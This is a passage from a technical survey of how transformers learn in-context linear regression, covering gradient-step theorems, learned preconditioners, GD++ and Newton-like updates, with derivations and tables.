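An extra attention layer can merge xᵢ and yᵢ into one token, as the next layer requires. Von Oswald and colleagues give each token additional entries that encode its position. At the token holding xᵢ, the query matrix produces the position code of the next token, which holds yᵢ. Attention then selects that token, and the value matrix copies yᵢ into the token holding xᵢ.

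To check whether training finds this solution, the team trained two attention layers on alternating x and y tokens. The network matched the loss of one gradient step, as expected if the first layer only merges tokens. Training took about ten times as long as with merged tokens, and the time varied greatly between random seeds. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token, while other tokens still had little effect. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax, which is good at singling out one position. The team calls these findings preliminary.

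The same mechanism appears in models that predict the next item in a sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained seven-layer softmax transformers on sequences s₁, s₂, … from simulated dynamical systems, where each item is the label for the one before it. After training on linear systems whose full state was visible, a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but earlier items were much harder to recover. They also trained a single linear attention layer on tokens that already merged consecutive items. It learned a near-exact gradient step, along with the coefficients the step starts from. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) shows that a two-head softmax layer can compute such merged tokens. It also proves that, given these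 tokens, one gradient step is the best a linear attention layer can do in the paper's setting.

Merging every pair of neighbours causes errors when the same models receive regression prompts. The pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a real example, but the model also pairs yᵢ with the unrelated input xᵢ₊₁, so a prompt with n real examples also produces n − 1 false ones. In von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the error first rose and then fell as examples were added. OLS fitted to the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise.

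### The term "mesa-optimizer"

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers". Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Their main concern was safety, because the model's internal objective could differ from the one used to train it.

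Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that fits a model to its prompt by gradient descent, to stress that the network learns this algorithm through training. The inner objective is the squared error on the prompt's examples, and the training objective is the error on the query. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the network has goals beyond predicting labels.

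A single attention layer fits the original definition poorly. It computes one fixed formula that equals a gradient step, without evaluating the squared error or comparing candidate coefficients. A stack of layers comes closer, because the label entries hold the current residuals and each layer reduces the error further. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so the comparison of weights is more direct evidence of whether the model is an optimizer than a matching error curve is.

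## What training a single layer converges to as examples grow

Von Oswald and colleagues found by experiment that a linear attention layer learns to perform a step of gradient descent. Three theoretical papers from 2023 explain why. Their main results hold at every prompt length, but one gradient step does regression accurately only when the examples in the prompt far outnumber the dimensions.

### Three theorems about one layer

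Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that a linear attention layer achieves its lowest possible loss by computing a preconditioned gradient step. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) that training reaches this solution from a suitable starting point. For noisy labels, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) that every set of weights with the lowest loss computes a gradient step.

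All three papers study a single attention head whose tokens hold both x and y. They assume unlimited training prompts with a new task vector in each, so the loss is an average over all possible prompts. Their other assumptions differ:

| Paper | Covariance of x | Distribution of w | Label noise | Subject of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | any Λ | N(0, I) | no | global minimum |
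| Mahankali and colleagues, main result | I | N(0, I) | yes | global minimum |
| Mahankali and colleagues, extension | any Λ | N(0, Λ⁻¹) | yes | global minimum |
| Zhang and colleagues | any Λ | N(0, I) | no | convergence of training |

The last column matters because a theorem about the global minimum doesn't show that training finds it. The layer multiplies two sets of weights together, which makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck before reaching the global minimum.

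Zhang and colleagues rule this out for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They start from weights that are already zero in the right places. The product of the projection and value matrices has one non-zero entry, which passes labels to the output. The product of the key and query matrices is non-zero only in the d × d block that compares inputs. The zeros persist during training, so the layer behaves like a number multiplied by a matrix. The number and the matrix start at the same size, which must be small enough, and stay balanced as they grow.

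The paper leaves open whether other starting points work. The condition probably only makes the proof easier, since von Oswald and colleagues started from ordinary small random weights and reached the same solution.

The proof by Mahankali and colleagues explains why the layer learns a gradient step. Because ridge regression is optimal for these prompts, the loss equals, up to a constant, the average squared distance between the layer's implied coefficients and the ridge coefficients. The layer can only output a low-degree polynomial in the prompt, so the loss is lowest for the polynomial that comes closest to ridge regression.

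Two symmetries of the prompt distribution determine that polynomial. The first is reversing the signs of w and the noise, which reverses every label and the ridge coefficients, so any part of the layer's output that stays the same when the labels change sign doesn't help on average. The second is rotating all the inputs, so the best layer can't favour any direction. This leaves only a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is a gradient step from zero.

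Many nonlinear tasks have the same symmetries, such as predicting the labels of a neural network whose random Gaussian weights are drawn anew for each prompt. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best layer still computes one gradient step for *linear* regression, though the step size may differ. A gradient step found in trained weights therefore reflects the layer's limits as much as the task.

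### Deriving the learned preconditioner

The formula for the learned matrix Γ follows from a short calculation. Write S = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance of the inputs in one prompt. Without label noise, (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ equals Sw, so the layer predicts x′ᵀΓSw where the right answer is x′ᵀw. Averaging the squared difference over x′ ~ N(0, Λ) and w ~ N(0, I/d) gives the loss

(1/d) E tr[Λ(ΓS − I)(ΓS − I)ᵀ].

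This is quadratic in Γ, and setting its derivative to zero gives

Γ E[S²] = E[S].

The right-hand side is Λ. To find E[S²], expand S² as (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ xᵢxᵢᵀxⱼxⱼᵀ. Each of the n(n − 1) terms with i ≠ j averages Λ². Each of the n terms with i = j averages E[‖x‖²xxᵀ], which for a Gaussian is 2Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ. Adding them up gives

E[S²] = Λ[(1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ/n)I],

and therefore

Γ = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ/n)I]⁻¹.

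This is the preconditioner in the theorems of Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, though Zhang and colleagues use Γ for the matrix before inversion. The calculation assumes that the layer already reduces to a single matrix Γ. The harder part of the theorems is showing that no other use of the weights lowers the loss.

Label noise adds (σ²/n) tr(ΛΓΛΓᵀ) to the loss. The same steps then give

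Γ = [(1 + 1/n)Λ + ((tr Λ + dσ²)/n)I]⁻¹.

### What the terms mean

For long prompts, 1/n and tr Λ/n both vanish and Γ becomes Λ⁻¹, which undoes the differences in variance between directions.

For short prompts, the trace term dominates and shrinks the prediction towards zero. Ahn and colleagues describe it as a regulariser that becomes stronger when examples are few and the inputs vary widely. The best ridge penalty for noiseless labels is zero, but a single gradient step still benefits from shrinkage because it estimates each coefficient separately. When it estimates the first coefficient, the other coordinates' contributions to the labels act as random noise, which averages out only as n grows. OLS removes this interference exactly by inverting S.

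The formula with label noise allows a precise comparison with ridge regression. The optimal ridge penalty is dσ², and tr Λ is d times the variance of the signal w·x, so the preconditioner shrinks the estimate as if the signal were a second source of label noise.

The effect is uneven when some directions have little variance. Take d = 20, with ten directions of variance 1.9 and ten of variance 0.1. Without label noise, Γ multiplies the two kinds of direction by these factors:

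| Examples n | Context ratio α | Factor for variance 1.9 | Factor for variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.41 | 1.66 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.50 | 4.99 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.52 | 9.09 |
| unlimited | ∞ | 0.53 | 10 |

The last row is Λ⁻¹. At 200 examples, the factor for the high-variance directions is within 6% of its limit, but the factor for the low-variance directions is only half its limit. In a direction with variance λ, the trace term is negligible once n is much larger than tr Λ/λ. The required prompt length therefore depends on the smallest variance as well as on d.

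For standard inputs (Λ = I), the preconditioner is a scalar step size, n/(n + d + 1). When d is large, this is about α/(1 + α), which is ½ at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 100. With label noise, the step size becomes n/(n + d + 1 + dσ²), and the formula of Mahankali and colleagues gives the same value. The learned layer is then von Oswald and colleagues' construction with this particular step size.

The distribution of w also affects the preconditioner. In their extension, Mahankali and colleagues draw w from N(0, Λ⁻¹), so coefficients tend to be larger in directions where the inputs vary less. Every direction then contributes equally to the labels and needs the same shrinkage, so the preconditioner is exactly a scalar multiple of Λ⁻¹ at any prompt length.

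### Why one fixed matrix is enough for long prompts

OLS and the trained layer both compute their predictions from the vector (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. When n ≥ d, OLS multiplies this vector by S⁻¹, which it recomputes for each prompt, while the layer multiplies it by the fixed matrix Γ. As n grows with d fixed, S approaches Λ in every prompt by the law of large numbers, and Γ approaches Λ⁻¹. Γ therefore approximates S⁻¹, and the layer's prediction x′ᵀΓSw approaches x′ᵀw.

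S is close to the identity only when n is large relative to d. For standard inputs, the average squared difference between S and the identity, summed over all entries and divided by d, is (d + 1)/n, or about 1/α. If n and d grow in proportion, S therefore doesn't converge to the identity, and the error of one step stays well above zero.

Preconditioning is necessary when Λ is not a multiple of the identity. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plain gradient step of size 1 predicts x′ᵀΛw in the limit, so it stays wrong even with unlimited examples. No other step size corrects this, but a fixed preconditioner can if all prompts share the same Λ. For one family of tasks in which Λ varies between prompts, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) prove in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* that a single layer can fail at any prompt length.

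Even where the theorems apply, an error that tends to zero can be much larger than necessary. For standard inputs in high dimension, the best single step has an excess error of

(1 + σ²)/(1 + α + σ²).

For large α this is about (1 + σ²)/α, compared with σ²/α for OLS. At σ² = 0.25, the trained layer needs about five times as many examples as OLS to reach the same accuracy. This ratio grows as the noise falls. On noiseless prompts, OLS is exact once n ≥ d, but the layer is never exact. One step is optimal for long contexts only in the sense that its excess error goes to zero.

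### Training at one length and testing at another

Zhang and colleagues also calculated what happens when test prompts have a different length. Let n be the number of examples in each training prompt and m the number in a test prompt. For noiseless labels, Λ = I and w ~ N(0, I/d), their bound on the excess error becomes

(d + 1)/m + ((d + 1)/n)².

The first term comes from the difference between the test prompt's sample covariance and Λ. The second comes from the shrinkage the layer learned for prompts of length n, and its bound grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest across input directions.

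The paper summarises the bound as O(1/m + 1/n²), leaving out factors that depend on the dimension and covariance. In terms of examples per dimension, the two terms are about d/m and 1/α², so neither shrinks when the dimension grows in proportion to prompt length. At m = n = d the bound is about 2, although always predicting zero has an error of only 1. The bound is therefore informative for long prompts but gives little information about prompts with few examples per dimension.

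An exact formula is available for standard inputs. Duraisamy (2024), in *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent*, derived the expected error of one gradient step of any size η. For a task vector of length 1, the excess error is

(1 − η)² + η²(d + 1 + dσ²)/m.

The first term is large when η is small, because a small step leaves much of w unlearned, and the second grows with η because a larger step amplifies the randomness of the prompt. The best η for a given m balances the two, but a trained layer keeps the η that was best for n.

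The next table applies the formula to a layer trained on noiseless prompts with d = 20 and n = 40, the sizes in Garg and colleagues' main experiment. Its learned step size is 40/61, or 0.66. The second column gives the error if the layer divides its sum by the actual number of examples, as in the analysis of Zhang and colleagues. The third gives the error if it always divides by 40, and the last gives the error of a step size tuned to the test length.

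| Test examples m | Divides by m | Always divides by 40 | Step tuned to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 33 | 0.05 |

A layer that divides by m improves with longer prompts, but its error never falls below (1 − η)² = 0.12. This error remains even with unlimited test examples because the layer still shrinks its predictions as if it had only 40. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that finite training prompts leave an error that no test prompt can remove.

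Dividing by a fixed number is much worse, because the effective step grows with m. In the length test by He and colleagues, with d = 5 and 40 training examples, linear attention's error began to rise once prompts passed about 40 examples.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers test prompts whose labels aren't a linear function of the inputs, as long as the inputs have the same covariance as in training. As both n and m grow, the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor for the prompt. This follows from the form of the prediction, since Λ⁻¹ times the average of yx is the population version of least squares however the labels were produced.

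### A softmax head on a long prompt

The theorems so far are about linear attention. With softmax, a layer approximates a gradient step when its attention scores are small, but also adds the average label ȳ. More recent work shows that long prompts make softmax attention linear even when the scores are not small, provided the tokens are Gaussian.

Softmax weights each token z in proportion to exp(u·z), where u is a linear function of the query. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, multiplying their density by exp(u·z) gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and mean μ + Cu. In an infinitely long prompt, the softmax average equals this new mean, so it is linear in u and therefore in the query.

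Regression prompts meet the condition because, for a fixed w, the tokens (x, y) are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance between x and y is Λw. If the value matrix passes on only the labels, the label part of the output is x′ᵀMΛw for some learned matrix M. Linear attention gives the same expression with S in place of Λ, and S approaches Λ for long prompts. The average label tends to zero, so it does not affect the limit.

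Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove how fast a finite prompt approaches this limit. The expected squared distance between the two outputs is at most

c₁s⁶ ln(n)/n^(c₂/s²),

where s measures the spread of the tokens, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the attention weights. The same kind of bound holds for the gradients used in training, with slightly larger factors. Because the exponent c₂/s² can be small and depends on the weights, the bound doesn't give a practical estimate of how many examples are enough.

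The slow rate comes from the exponential, which can give a few examples most of the weight. If the scores for a query have variance v, the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives about n·e⁻ᵛ for a prompt of n examples. With 1,000 examples, the effective size is about 370 at v = 1 and about 18 at v = 4.

*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) derives explicit rates for a single layer with Gaussian tokens. Boursier and Boyer describe these rates as sharper than their own, but the rates apply only to the moments of the output distribution, such as its mean and covariance. A result about training also needs control of the gradients.

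Boursier and Boyer use their gradient bound to extend the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues to softmax. Over any fixed training time, a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts follows almost the same path as one trained on infinitely long prompts. If that time is long enough for the infinite-prompt layer to nearly converge, the finite-prompt layer ends it with almost the same loss, and gradient flow can't increase the loss afterwards. For noiseless prompts with any invertible Λ, longer prompts can therefore make the softmax layer's final error as small as desired, provided the starting weights satisfy essentially the same condition as in the linear case.

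The theorem gives no rate for training, so how long the prompts need to be is unknown. It proves that the loss ends up low, but not that the weights converge at any fixed n. Boursier and Boyer note that Chen and colleagues obtained explicit training rates in 2024, but only for inputs with equal variance in all directions.

The experiments used d = 5, noise variance 0.1 and ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The softmax and linear layers followed increasingly similar training paths as the prompts got longer. When training and test prompts had the same length, linear attention had the lower error at every length, although the gap narrowed as the length increased. On this task, softmax attention therefore doesn't provide a better single-layer solution than the linear attention assumed in the 2023 theorems.

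### What additional heads change

For softmax layers, He and colleagues use an approximate formula for the loss with standard inputs to estimate how much worse a single head is than two.

Suppose a head gives example i the score ω xᵢ·x′. For a typical query the scores have variance dω², and the approximate loss contains a factor exp(dω²)/n, the inverse of the effective sample size described above. A small ω lets ȳ swamp the useful part of the output, while a large one reduces the effective sample size. The best compromise is ω = 1/√d, where the effective sample size is n/e. The lowest excess error for one head is then

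e(1 + σ²)/(α + e(1 + σ²)).

This is the error of a linear attention layer with α/e examples per dimension. By this estimate, one softmax head needs e (about 2.7) times as many examples as linear attention to reach the same accuracy.

Two heads with opposite signs avoid the compromise because they cancel ȳ. They can use a very small ω with a large output weight, which restores the effective sample size to n. As ω approaches zero, the pair's step size approaches α/(1 + α + σ²), the same as for linear attention in high dimension.

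The trained weights fit this account. With d = 5, n = 40 and σ² = 0.1, a single head learned ω ≈ 0.52, near the predicted 0.45. Two heads learned ω ≈ ±0.13, with output weights of about ±3.5. Their combined step size was 0.887, close to the predicted 0.879. A network with four heads learned the same predictor, with two heads sharing one role and another shrinking to almost zero. When the inputs were correlated, the heads learned a full matrix instead of ω and performed a preconditioned step.

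The exponential was not essential. He and colleagues replaced it with other functions that are roughly linear near zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), and kept the division that makes the weights sum to one. The trained pairs of heads still computed a gradient step, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01.

The theory behind these results is less complete than the theorems for linear attention. He and colleagues prove that the gradient step minimises the approximate loss among weights that already have the two-sign pattern, but they acknowledge having no such guarantee for the true loss. For a fixed number of heads, their main statement bounds the difference between the two losses by a multiple of d/n^(1/5), which is small only when n is much larger than d⁵. The approximation looks accurate in their plots at d = 5 and n = 40, far outside that range, so the bound is probably loose.

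He and colleagues also call the learned predictor nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportionality factor". Their comparison includes the label noise, which brings the ratio of errors closer to one. At α = 8 and σ² = 0.1, in high dimension, the total error of the gradient step is 1.9 times that of optimal ridge regression. The excess errors, which leave out the noise, are 0.121 for the gradient step and 0.014 for ridge regression, a ratio of more than eight.

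Softmax adjusts its division to the prompt length, but the overall step size is still the one learned for prompts of length n. A trained pair of heads should therefore have the same kind of minimum error as a linear layer that divides by m. In He and colleagues' experiment, this minimum would be only about 0.015. Even with 100 examples, the most they tested, the randomness of the prompt caused more error than that, which would explain why the error kept falling over the whole range.

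## What several layers learn

Transformers with several layers match least squares on prompts too short for a single gradient step to be accurate. More layers allow more steps, but trained networks also improve more with each layer than plain gradient descent does with each step.

### Repeating the step

In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer replaces the labels with residuals, and the next layer continues from there. Suppose layer l multiplies its step by a learned matrix Γₗ. Without label noise, the remaining error in the coefficients after L layers is

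w − w(L) = (I − Γ_L S) ⋯ (I − Γ₁S) w,

where S = XᵀX/n as before. When n = d and both are large, L plain gradient steps leave at least 1/(L + 1) of the signal's variance, even with the best size for each step. Five layers would still leave 17%.

The one-layer theorems don't extend easily to several layers, because the loss is a high-degree polynomial in the weights. Ahn and colleagues proved that the multi-layer loss has some stationary points where the transformer carries out gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is zero at these points, so training could stop there, but the proof doesn't show that training reaches them or that they are global minima.

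*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, gives a stronger result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times. At the global minimum, a linear attention layer looped L times takes exactly L preconditioned gradient steps, and its preconditioner approaches Λ⁻¹, the inverse input covariance, as prompts get longer. The paper also proves that, for standard inputs, gradient flow reduces the loss to a floor that vanishes as n grows. Training can't get stuck above that floor because the gradient there is never zero.

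The theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. With d = 10 and two loops, it requires about 650 million examples per prompt. Its lower bound on the preconditioner is uninformative until n exceeds about 4 × 10¹³. In the experiments, much shorter prompts were enough. With d = 5, the learned matrix came close to the identity even for some n below d, which the theory doesn't explain.

Gatmiry and colleagues also found that one layer looped L times reached about the same loss as L separate layers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when they ran for more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. By contrast, von Oswald and colleagues' single layer had diverged when it was applied repeatedly.

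The theorem also fixes some weights at zero so that layers can change the labels but not the inputs. It therefore doesn't establish whether a layer free to change both would still learn to take plain gradient steps.

### GD++: changing the inputs as well

Von Oswald and colleagues trained layers that had this freedom, mostly at n = d = 10. They looped one layer twice and also trained a stack of five separate layers. Both networks had lower losses than the same number of plain gradient steps with tuned step sizes. A variant of gradient descent that the team named GD++ described them much better. For every token, including the query, it makes two changes at once:

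x ← x − (γ/n) Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·x)

y ← y − (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The second line is the usual gradient step. The first line uses the same inner products, so one attention head can compute both lines if its value matrix passes on xᵢ along with yᵢ. In matrix form, the first line multiplies every input by I − γS.

This changes the curvature of the regression problem. The new inputs have the covariance matrix (I − γS)S(I − γS), so each eigenvalue s becomes

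s(1 − γs)².

For a suitable γ, large eigenvalues shrink by a larger factor than small ones. This brings the eigenvalues closer together, so a single step size suits all directions better.

The three-example prompt used earlier to illustrate attention shows the effect. Its matrix S has eigenvalues 1 and 1/3, and two plain gradient descent steps of size 1 predicted 5/3 for the query (1, −1), while OLS predicts 3. With γ = 0.523, the first layer changes both eigenvalues to 0.227. A second layer with η = 1/0.227 = 4.40 then matches the OLS prediction exactly for every query.

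Two plain steps of sizes 1 and 3 would also solve this example, because it has only two eigenvalues. The advantage of GD++ grows with depth. After L plain steps, the remaining error is a polynomial of degree L in S. GD++ triples the degree of the eigenvalues at each layer, so its error polynomial has degree (3ᴸ − 1)/2 after L layers. Five layers give degree 121 instead of 5, although the coefficients of the GD++ polynomial can't be chosen freely.

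Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether trained values of γ had the expected effect. Across 10,000 prompts with 25 examples each, they found that the eigenvalues of XᵀX ranged from 0.097 to 7.7. The trained γ for this prompt length was 0.099 in the same units. With this γ, the formula above maps the range to 0.095–1.50, which cuts the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue from about 80 to 16. A slightly larger γ would be best for these extremes, but the team notes that this simple analysis ignores how often each eigenvalue occurs.

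The evidence for GD++ is strongest for the looped network. Its predictions and implied coefficients aligned almost perfectly with those of GD++, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones did not raise the loss. The five-layer network also matched GD++ closely, with a loss near zero, after η and γ were tuned separately for each layer. But averaging its weights with the constructed ones did raise the loss, so the evidence that it implements GD++ comes only from its predictions.

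### Steps and condition numbers

The number of gradient steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the condition number of S, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When this ratio is large, plain gradient descent needs many steps, which makes it a less plausible explanation of what shallow transformers do.

*Transformers as Statisticians* constructs transformers in which each layer carries out one gradient step, using at most three heads and ReLU in place of softmax. The number of layers needed is about 2c times the logarithm of the ratio between the largest possible prediction and the allowed error, where c is the condition number. In high dimension at α = 2, c is 34, so an accuracy of one part in a thousand takes about 470 layers, compared with the 12 in Garg's network.

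The least-squares result also requires n to be at least about d, up to logarithmic factors. With fewer examples, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and c is infinite. Ridge regression avoids this because the penalty adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue, and the corresponding result allows n as small as d/10. At α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the optimal penalty reduces c from 34 to about 14 and the layer count to about 200, which is still far more layers than trained networks use.

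Newton's iteration for a matrix inverse, also known as the Newton–Schulz method, needs far fewer steps. It improves an estimate M of S⁻¹ by

M(k+1) = 2M(k) − M(k) S M(k).

Multiplying out shows what this does to the error:

I − M(k+1)S = (I − M(k)S)².

Each Newton iteration squares the error, whereas t gradient steps reduce it to (I − ηS)ᵗ. Therefore, k Newton iterations started from M(0) = ηI give exactly the same coefficients as 2ᵏ gradient steps. The number of Newton iterations needed grows with the logarithm of the condition number.

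The next table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error in every direction by a factor of 1,000. In the third column, each gradient step can have a different size, chosen in advance for the range of eigenvalues (the classical Chebyshev method). The last column is for GD++ with γ = 1/(3s) and η = 1/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue at that layer.

| Condition number | Gradient descent, one step size | Gradient descent, best step sizes | Newton's iteration | GD++ |
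|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 118 | 22 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 346 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 381 | 16 | 15 |

Despite its name, GD++ converges about as fast as Newton's iteration. With these settings, each layer divides a large condition number by about 2.25, and the error falls even faster once the eigenvalues are close together. By step count, GD++ belongs with second-order methods, which correct for curvature, rather than first-order methods, which use only gradients.

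### Matching layers to iterations

The main case for a second-order method comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a standard 12-layer softmax transformer in the same way as Garg and colleagues, with d = 20, up to 40 examples and no label noise. To get predictions from each layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout on that layer's hidden vectors. They then ran gradient descent and Newton's iteration on the same prompts. For each layer, they found the number of steps of each algorithm that gave the highest cosine similarity between the algorithm's prediction errors across a prompt and the layer's.

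Layers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 best matched 2, 5, 8, 10 and 14 Newton iterations, respectively. Each layer therefore added about three iterations, until both methods had nearly converged to OLS. The best-matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth. Layer 6 matched about 50 steps and layer 7 about 200, so one layer did the work of about 150 gradient steps. Comparing implied coefficients gave the same pattern, and a 24-layer network converged at a similar rate.

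The two sets of matches are consistent with each other. Fu and colleagues started Newton's iteration from a multiple of S instead of the identity, which slows early progress in weak directions. From that start, k iterations are roughly equivalent to 2^((k+1)/2) gradient steps. This gives 45 steps for 10 iterations and 181 for 14, close to the measured 50 and 200. At three iterations per layer, the equivalent number of gradient steps therefore grows almost threefold with each layer.

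Fu and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the new readouts alone could explain the improvement across layers. Readouts are trained to extract good predictions, so they could in principle make a layer look more advanced than it is. When the same procedure was applied to a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, predictions did not improve from layer to layer, which makes this explanation less likely.

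They also tested inputs for which gradient descent is slow, taking about 2,000 steps to converge. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, and the directions changed at random with every prompt. The 12-layer transformer still performed well and matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for standard inputs. The network must have used the prompt itself to correct for the curvature, because no fixed preconditioner suits all the random directions.

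Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's iteration specifically. BFGS, which builds an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also matched the layers at a steady rate. The conjugate gradient method, which needs steps proportional to the square root of the condition number, fell behind. This also counts against plain gradient descent with well-chosen step sizes, whose step count grows at the same rate.

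They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Each token holds its input x and the product Mx, and the attention sum

(1/n) Σ Mxᵢ (xᵢ·Mx)

equals MSMx. Subtracting this from 2Mx gives the next iterate applied to x. Three more layers set up the iteration and five read out the prediction. No token has to store M itself, so the width grows only in proportion to d, whereas the Sherman–Morrison construction of Akyürek and colleagues needed d². In line with this, trained one-head networks matched OLS at d = 20 with a width of 32 or 64 but failed with smaller widths.

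### What GD++ explains of the match

GD++ accounts for much of this evidence. It adapts to random input directions because it transforms the inputs with the prompt's own S. Under GD++, the equivalent number of gradient steps also grows exponentially with the number of layers. This number is roughly proportional to the condition number a method can handle, which GD++ multiplies by 2.25 per layer at the settings in the table. Larger values of γ can raise the factor to almost 7 when the condition number is large. Fu and colleagues measured almost threefold growth per layer, which is within this range. Their own construction would perform only one Newton iteration per layer, not three.

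Fu and colleagues' argument against first-order methods relies on lower bounds for algorithms that use one gradient per step. These bounds don't apply to GD++, because each layer also replaces the data used to compute the next gradient. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues acknowledge a 2024 finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration by implicitly approximating the inverse, and they take it as support for their own position. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call such a method gradient descent.

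GD++ leaves other parts of the result unexplained. Fu's network used softmax, feed-forward layers and separate tokens for inputs and labels, and nobody in this exchange compared its weights with those of GD++. GD++ also doesn't explain the first two layers, which made little progress but may have been merging tokens. The similar convergence rates are consistent with several algorithms in the same family.

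### The same update in later work

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from trained weights in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Regression is a special case in which the missing block is the query's label. Their matrices had 18 visible rows and columns but only rank 10, with condition numbers around 1,000.

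The team removed attention heads and simplified the weights while checking that performance did not suffer. One head per layer was enough, and its weight products were almost diagonal, with only three numbers varying between layers. The resulting formula reproduced the network's internal values at every layer to within a mean squared difference of about 0.0005. With a single label and a single query, the formula is the GD++ update. This partly addresses a gap in von Oswald and colleagues' five-layer experiment, where the weights had not matched under a simple rescaling.

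The same update appeared under two other constraints. In one, each head had access only to the data on one of several simulated machines. In the other, the attention matrices had low rank, and the network applied the update to a random projection of the data.

Lutz and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the condition number, and only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the required accuracy. Their proof uses the settings in the last column of the table above. Training produced larger values, with γ near 1/s and η near 1.9/s, where s is about the largest eigenvalue seen in a training batch. The theorem covers a version of the learned algorithm with smaller γ and η.

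The team prefers the name EAGLE to GD++. They argue that training gives the network no information about coefficients to optimise, and that the update resembles Newton–Schulz more than gradient descent. On an ordinary computer, each iteration takes more computation than a gradient step because it multiplies whole matrices. This matters less in a transformer because attention compares all pairs of examples anyway.

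In November 2026, Lutz, Haris and colleagues used a related idea to develop a new numerical method in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*. They trained a separate softmax network on noiseless prompts with n = d = 15. At every layer, they randomly rotated the examples and coordinates so that the network could not rely on a particular coordinate system. The median condition number of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

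Each layer of this network replaces the system Xw = y with CXw = Cy, where the matrix C mixes the examples. The solution w stays the same, but the system becomes easier to solve. GD++ does this too when γ = η, with C = I − (η/n)XXᵀ. In the softmax network, C instead comes from attention weights. A formula with two numbers per layer predicted the trained network's outputs with an R² above 0.98.

The researchers turned this formula into RAPID, a preconditioning algorithm that needs no trained network. It alternates random rotations with small corrections between pairs of rows. RAPID improved the condition number of all 31 matrices they took from a standard collection of real-world problems. Its convergence proof covers only an idealised version. The result also applies less directly to standard transformers, because the network included the random rotations during both training and analysis.

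### Prompts with unequal noise

Most of these experiments used noiseless labels, where the aim is to invert S accurately. If the noise level varies between prompts, the best ridge penalty varies too, and step sizes fixed in the weights can suit only one noise level. Lutz and colleagues credit Vladymyrov and colleagues' 2024 work on linear transformers with revealing new optimization strategies for noisy regression.

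The attention formula allows at least one way to adapt to a prompt's noise level. If the query and key matrices also pass on the label entries, each layer from the second on can multiply the current prediction by 1 − b·r̄, where r̄ is the mean squared residual of the examples and b is a learned constant. Noisier prompts have larger residuals, so their predictions shrink more, much as they would under a larger ridge penalty.

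### Dividing with layer normalization

All the methods so far are iterative. The two-layer network that Hagiwara built for one input variable instead divides by the variance directly, using layer normalization. To set up the division, its second layer produces four numbers at each token:

(V, εC(x − x̄), −εC(x − x̄), −V).

Here x̄ is the mean of the inputs, V their variance, C their covariance with the labels, and ε a very small constant. The four numbers have mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly V/√2. Dividing by this standard deviation turns the second entry into √2 ε(C/V)(x − x̄), which contains the least-squares slope C/V.

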